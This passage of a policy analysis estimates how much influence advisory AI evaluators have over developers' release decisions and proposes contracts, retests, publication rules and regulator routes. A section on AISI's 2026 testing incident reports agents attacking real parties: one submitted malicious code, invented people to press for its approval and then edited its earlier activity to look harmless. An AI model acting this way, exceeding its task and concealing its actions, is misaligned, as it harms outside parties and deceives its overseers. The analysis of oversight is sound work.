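Advisory evaluators may have had influence that the public record doesn't show. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order against Anthropic, and its staff could have advised on either June decision. OpenAI may have discussed GPT-6.1 with outside testers. But the known results of outside testing, on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, don't explain the decisions.

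Amazon came closest to changing a release from outside the developer. Its researchers had no power over Anthropic, and many experts thought their finding was minor. But Amazon's CEO, Andy Jassy, could take it directly to White House officials, who had the legal means to act on it the same day.

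## Predicting and raising the influence of an advisory AI evaluator

AISI and METR rarely have Amazon's access to officials who can order a model taken offline. They can still use the records of older advisory bodies and the few AI cases so far to estimate how a developer will respond to their advice, but they have to allow for some large differences between the older bodies and the AI cases.

### What carries over from older bodies

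Recipients of advice make small changes more readily than large ones. This was true of British ministers, builders and AI developers, and it should remain true because small changes are less burdensome in any field. The FDA is a partial exception, but it rules on other organizations' products.

The NTSB's 82% adoption rate is a poor guide to what a developer will do by launch day, because it has no time limit. The NTSB usually gives its advice after people have died, and it can wait years for a recipient to act. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers rarely get a model more than a few weeks before launch and often have only days to test it.

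The NTSB doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash, but an AI developer can refuse to share its next model with an evaluator. A government can also intervene, as the White House did in September 2026 when it asked developers to keep new models from AISI.

There are also very few frontier developers. If an evaluator advises five companies equally often and one of them stops following its advice, the evaluator's adoption rate could fall by 20 percentage points. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to a company's past responses than to any average across companies.

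Finally, a developer can change a model's safeguards after release more easily than a builder can move a finished power station. This makes late advice more useful, but it also gives executives a defensible reason to release a model before fixing its problems. Some problems appear only once a model is in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider internal use, and that the most worrying behavior emerged only afterward. It concludes that staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorization should matter more than a single test before launch.

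### A forecasting procedure

An evaluator, or anyone watching one, could make a forecast in five steps:

1. Reduce the advice to one action with a deadline, normally the launch date.
2. Classify the action by its cost to the developer, as a disclosure, repair, staged release, delay or cancellation.
3. Take a starting rate from the nearest comparison. The same developer's past responses are best, followed by other AI cases and then older bodies.
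4. Adjust the rate for publicity, follow-up and legal backing.
5. Write down a range and the reasons for it before the developer replies.

Suppose an evaluator gives ten pieces of advice over several releases. Two ask for a disclosure, five for a repair, and one each for a staged release, a delay and a cancellation. The table shows the chance, in two cases, that the developer follows each piece of advice in time for the release. In the first case, the evaluator reports privately, doesn't follow up and has no link to a regulator. In the second, it publishes its advice, follows up with a retest, and can send its findings to a regulator that may act on them but doesn't have to. The percentages are the author's judgment, not measurements.

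| Advice | Nearest comparison | None of the three features | All three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (2) | Anthropic's system card, which included Apollo's advice | 50% (30–70%) | 90% (80–95%) |
| Repair (5) | Developers' responses to AISI's and CAISI's jailbreaks | 60% (40–80%) | 85% (70–95%) |
| Staged release (1) | The reactor committee's advice to start at low power | 10% (3–25%) | 35% (15–60%) |
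| Delay (1) | Drug committees' advice to wait for a trial | 5% (1–15%) | 25% (10–50%) |
| Cancellation (1) | British planning decisions reversed by an assessment | 1% (0–3%) | 8% (2–20%) |
| Expected total | | 4.2 of 10 (2.6–5.8) | 6.7 of 10 (5.4–8.0) |

The ranges for the totals are wide because they assume that every estimate is wrong in the same direction.

The rate for repairs starts at 60%, although developers made repairs in all five published cases where government testers broke their safeguards. Companies choose which cases to describe and probably describe the ones they fixed. Publicity adds perhaps 7 points and legal backing 5. Follow-up adds 13 because a retest reveals repairs that the developer forgot or only half finished.

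The closest comparison for a delay is the three drug votes in which advisers wanted to wait for trial results. The FDA waited in one of the three cases. The starting rate for AI developers is much lower, at 5%, because a developer loses revenue by waiting and the FDA doesn't. Publicity adds 5 percentage points. Follow-up adds only 2 because a reminder doesn't reduce the revenue lost by waiting. Legal backing adds 13 points. It doesn't add more because transport regulators had the power to act on the NTSB's advice for decades and often chose not to.

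With all three features, the expected total rises by about 60%, from 4.2 to 6.7. For the three expensive requests, it rises about fourfold, from 0.16 to 0.68. But even an adviser with all three features should expect a developer to refuse most requests for a delay.

Some of these adoptions would have happened without any advice. Suppose the developer had already planned two of the five repairs and had a 20% chance of making each disclosure anyway. Then 2.4 of the expected adoptions would have happened without the evaluator, so its advice accounts for 1.8 expected changes in the first case and 4.3 in the second. The three features therefore more than double its influence, which the adoption rate alone would not show.

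### Access and the right to publish

An evaluator first needs enough time with the model. It could ask for a contract that sets a minimum number of weeks between receiving a near-final version and the launch, and lists the versions, safeguards and computing power it will get. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for "frontier AI auditing", in which private auditors would check developers' safety claims using confidential information. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo, so they have a stake in the idea.

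Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and give rough costs, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can do | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Test one system, switch safety filters on and off, and interview key staff | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Repeat some of the company's own tests, read records of its decisions, and interview staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
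| 3, high | Several years | Examine any system or decision, with full access to the models | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Detect deliberate deception, using tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. These sums are small for a company that builds frontier models, so time is the greater burden. A fixed testing period could delay a launch while rivals release their models, and the final version may not exist several weeks before release. Testing successive versions, as AISI did with OpenAI in 2025, reduces both problems.

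Skilled testers are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. An evaluator would therefore have to choose which models to test. For example, the AI Security Institute concentrated in its first year on models likely to match or beat the best available.

A contract can't help if the developer refuses to sign one. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors follow a rule from financial auditing and draw an adverse conclusion when a company withholds access without a good reason. This would give a developer some reason to cooperate, as long as customers or officials read the auditor's report.

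The same contract should settle what the evaluator may publish. The developer could correct factual errors and ask the evaluator to remove attack details, but it could not block the conclusions or delay them until after the launch. Under the auditing proposal, the board and senior executives would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. Arguments over what to remove would take up staff time on both sides, and engineers might say less in interviews.

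The more serious risk is that developers will choose testers who ask for less. A common standard would make this harder, because developers would have few alternatives if most evaluators insisted on the same terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR and seven other organizations founded in December 2025, has drafted such a standard. It covers disclosure of who did the testing, what access they had and what limits they accepted on publication.

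### Written advice and a reply before launch

Evaluators should say what they want done, for example, "Before public release, make this attack fail in at least 99% of attempts." Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to include recommendations for fixing the problems it describes. To write good ones, an evaluator has to learn how the developer's safeguards work, which takes time away from testing.

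Evaluators have good reason to be cautious about giving advice, since the science is still young and they may be wrong, but the uncertainty doesn't affect all advice equally. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may not have found the right method. Evaluators therefore have solid grounds for advising a developer to wait for a repair when they have watched a model complete an attack, but much weaker grounds for advising that a model is safe to release when their attacks have failed. They could start by recommending only repairs and release delays.

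The developer should then reply to each recommendation before launching the model. It could say that it has done the work, that it will do it by a given date, or that it refuses and why. Whoever approves the launch should sign the reply, so that the safety team aren't the only people who see an unwelcome finding. Five working days would be a realistic deadline for a short list of recommendations.

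Such replies would take senior staff a few hours. But lawyers would probably write them, and commit the company to nothing. Printing the replies beside the advice would help a little, because readers could see which ones didn't address the advice. Brundage and colleagues suggest including the company's objections in the final record where appropriate, along with how the auditors dealt with them. They also want a separate process for unresolved disputes, such as arbitration, so that a disagreement doesn't hold up the whole audit.

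### Retesting the final model

Testers should check a promised fix on the version that customers will get. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without such a test, although AISI's original attack had taken only six hours. A retest should repeat the old attack and try some new ones. To show with 95% confidence that an attack works less than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 attempts without a success. That is easy if software can run the attempts, but takes a lot of work if each one needs an expert.

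The evaluator must also know that the model it tests is the one the company releases. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which a company changes a filter, a tool or the instructions around a model after the test. They report that providers have also swapped in weaker models without notice when their systems were overloaded. At the second level of assurance they propose, auditors would compare statistical signatures of the tested and released models to check that they match.

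Developers keep updating their products, so they could fairly object that there is no final model. It would be impractical for an evaluator to retest after every update, but it could state which changes would invalidate its result, such as a new safety filter or access to new tools, and withdraw the result when one occurs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. A developer could run the same test after each update and send the evaluator the results, though someone would still have to check that it had done so honestly.

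### A route to a regulator

An evaluator that finds a severe danger needs to be able to report it to someone other than the developer. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* tasked AISI with informing policy and providing tools for regulation, so passing findings to a regulator would suit its original purpose. But Britain has no AI regulator with power over releases, and in the EU such findings go through the EU's own scientific panel.

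The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would give auditors a more direct route to influence. According to *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), licensed private auditors would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model, even during development.

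This would make an auditor's warning much harder to ignore. It would also give developers a reason to show auditors less, so the audit has to be compulsory. Sexton concedes that a politician would still make the decision, and might act slowly or for the wrong reasons. Publishing criteria for using the emergency power and requiring an explanation of each decision would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

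### The case for a veto

Sexton thinks advice isn't enough, partly because developers can leave a voluntary system whenever they like. He wants a compulsory review of every frontier model before release, with models that fail barred from sale. He also argues that the United States already has a veto in practice, since the White House used export controls against Fable 5, but that it uses this power without systematic evaluation or predictable rules. He thinks a formal process would make its use more orderly.

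Either CAISI or licensed private auditors could run the review, and Sexton sees drawbacks in both. CAISI's budget is $15 million, and he says it would need at least $100 million a year. Government agencies can take years to decide, while developers release new models every few months, and a future administration could use the power against companies it disliked. Private auditors might be faster and less political, but the developers would be paying them. Sexton also points out that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the related Great American AI Act requires anyone to decide, before a model is released to the public, whether to block it.

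A veto would largely solve the problem of delay, where advice is weakest, but it would not improve the tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator reviews 40 models a year, two of which are dangerous, and that its tests catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. If the regulator vetoed every flagged model, it would stop an average of 1.6 dangerous models and 3.8 safe ones a year, so about 70% of its vetoes would be mistakes.

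These mistakes would matter much less if the regulator could only impose a short hold, for example two weeks, and had to present new evidence to extend it. Sexton also wants decisions to be temporary and reversible where possible. A short hold would often be long enough to repair and retest the model, and it seems a better first step than an open-ended power to refuse. But it would be too weak for a model whose danger couldn't be fixed quickly, and the case for a full veto is much stronger there.

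Advisory evaluators would still have work to do under either system, because the regulator would need evidence and METR or Apollo might well find something the regulator's staff had missed.

### How influence is lost or faked

Like the NTSB, an AI evaluator can raise its adoption rate by asking for less. In the worked example, if the evaluator without publicity, follow-up or legal backing replaced its three most demanding requests with requests for repairs, its expected adoption rate would rise from 42% to 58%, but it would no longer be trying to influence the most important decisions.

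Evaluators face the same temptation when they want to protect their access. Brundage and colleagues warn that they may avoid findings that could lose them access to the next model. Outsiders can't see what an evaluator deleted from a report, but they can see whether it ever asks the developer for a major concession, such as a delay. If an evaluator has tested 30 models and never asked for a delay, the models may not have needed one, or the evaluator may have been too reluctant to ask.

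Developers can create a false impression of influence by presenting a test as approval. The claim "Independent experts tested our model" may be true even if the experts had three days and disliked what they found. Financial auditors have long had a similar problem, because much of the public believes an audit guarantees there is no fraud. A test of a company's main product also reveals little about the other models it runs, including those that only its staff can use. Evaluators could require any developer that cites their work to include a sentence stating how long the test lasted and that it was not a clearance.

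An evaluator can also lose independence by relying too heavily on one client's fees. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting in the period before its collapse, so an honest audit would have put a great deal of income at risk. Some financial rules treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An AI auditor with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each, which exceeds both thresholds.

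Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry as other possible sources of money. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. A levy looks the most practical for now. It could pay for tests whatever the results, and it doesn't depend on insurers, some of which are trying to exclude AI harms from their policies. Someone other than the companies paying the levy should choose the auditors.

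### AISI's testing incident

Evaluators can also lose influence through their own mistakes. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents trying to solve a hacking challenge had acted against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs.

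According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

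AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' hacking safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Both were common practice, but AISI acknowledged that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable unless it went beyond its task. Faults like these let a developer blame the test instead of the model. AISI responded that some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

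AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its testing around October 1. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. AISI still ran some tests, including its simulations with Astra, but for about two months it was less able to advise on the abilities that worried governments most.

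AISI may have lost access to Mythos 5.1 because of the incident, which happened only weeks before Anthropic released the model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests after reviewing what went wrong. The White House's request to keep new models from AISI is another possible explanation, but the press did not report that request until September 24, and it is unclear whether the White House had already made it when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

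Private evaluators make such mistakes too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by one outside partner. The partner told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. Anthropic found the fourth, which that search had missed, while collecting material for an outside review by METR.

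AISI handled the aftermath well. Within a week it published its account and promised to tighten limits on internet access, introduce live monitoring and reassess how it designs its tests. Two months later it reported that it had done all three. This is more than most developers have done with AISI's findings, although AISI was judging its own work. In August it said it planned to have METR review the incident, and in October it published a further investigation of why the models had acted as they did (AISI, 2026).

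### What evaluators should publish

Nobody can measure an evaluator's influence from only the successes it chooses to announce. By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, but detailed public accounts of how developers responded to its findings that year cover only four systems. Recording each piece of advice in a table row with six fields would provide most of the missing information. The entries below are invented.

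| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Version tested and days of access before launch | Near-final version, 18 days |
| Action requested, its cost class and the date sent | Block one type of attack; repair; March 3 |
| Developer's reply and its date | Accepted, March 6 |
| Status at launch and six months later, and who checked | Partly done at launch, with 4 successes in 300 attempts; done by September; evaluator's retests |
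| Evidence that the developer had already planned the change | A plan dated February 20 covered part of it |
| Funding and limits on publication | Free computing credits; developer could remove attack details |

The evaluator should also list every model it tested, including those it had no advice on. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a developer ignored its advice or never received any. If a finding is too dangerous to describe, the row can include only its cost class and dates.

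The fifth field will be the hardest to fill, because only the developer knows what it had planned. The developer could show the evaluator a dated list of planned changes before testing starts, and the evaluator could publish only whether each recommendation was on the list. This would burden the developer very little and protect it from evaluators who claim credit for its work.

Evaluators that record the same fields could pool their results and check forecasts like those in the worked example. If the 60% estimate for repairs is right, developers should make between about 23 and 37 of the next 50 repairs that evaluators request through private advice alone. The forecast for delays will take much longer to check, because at a true rate of 5%, an evaluator could request 20 delays and still have about a one in three chance of getting none.
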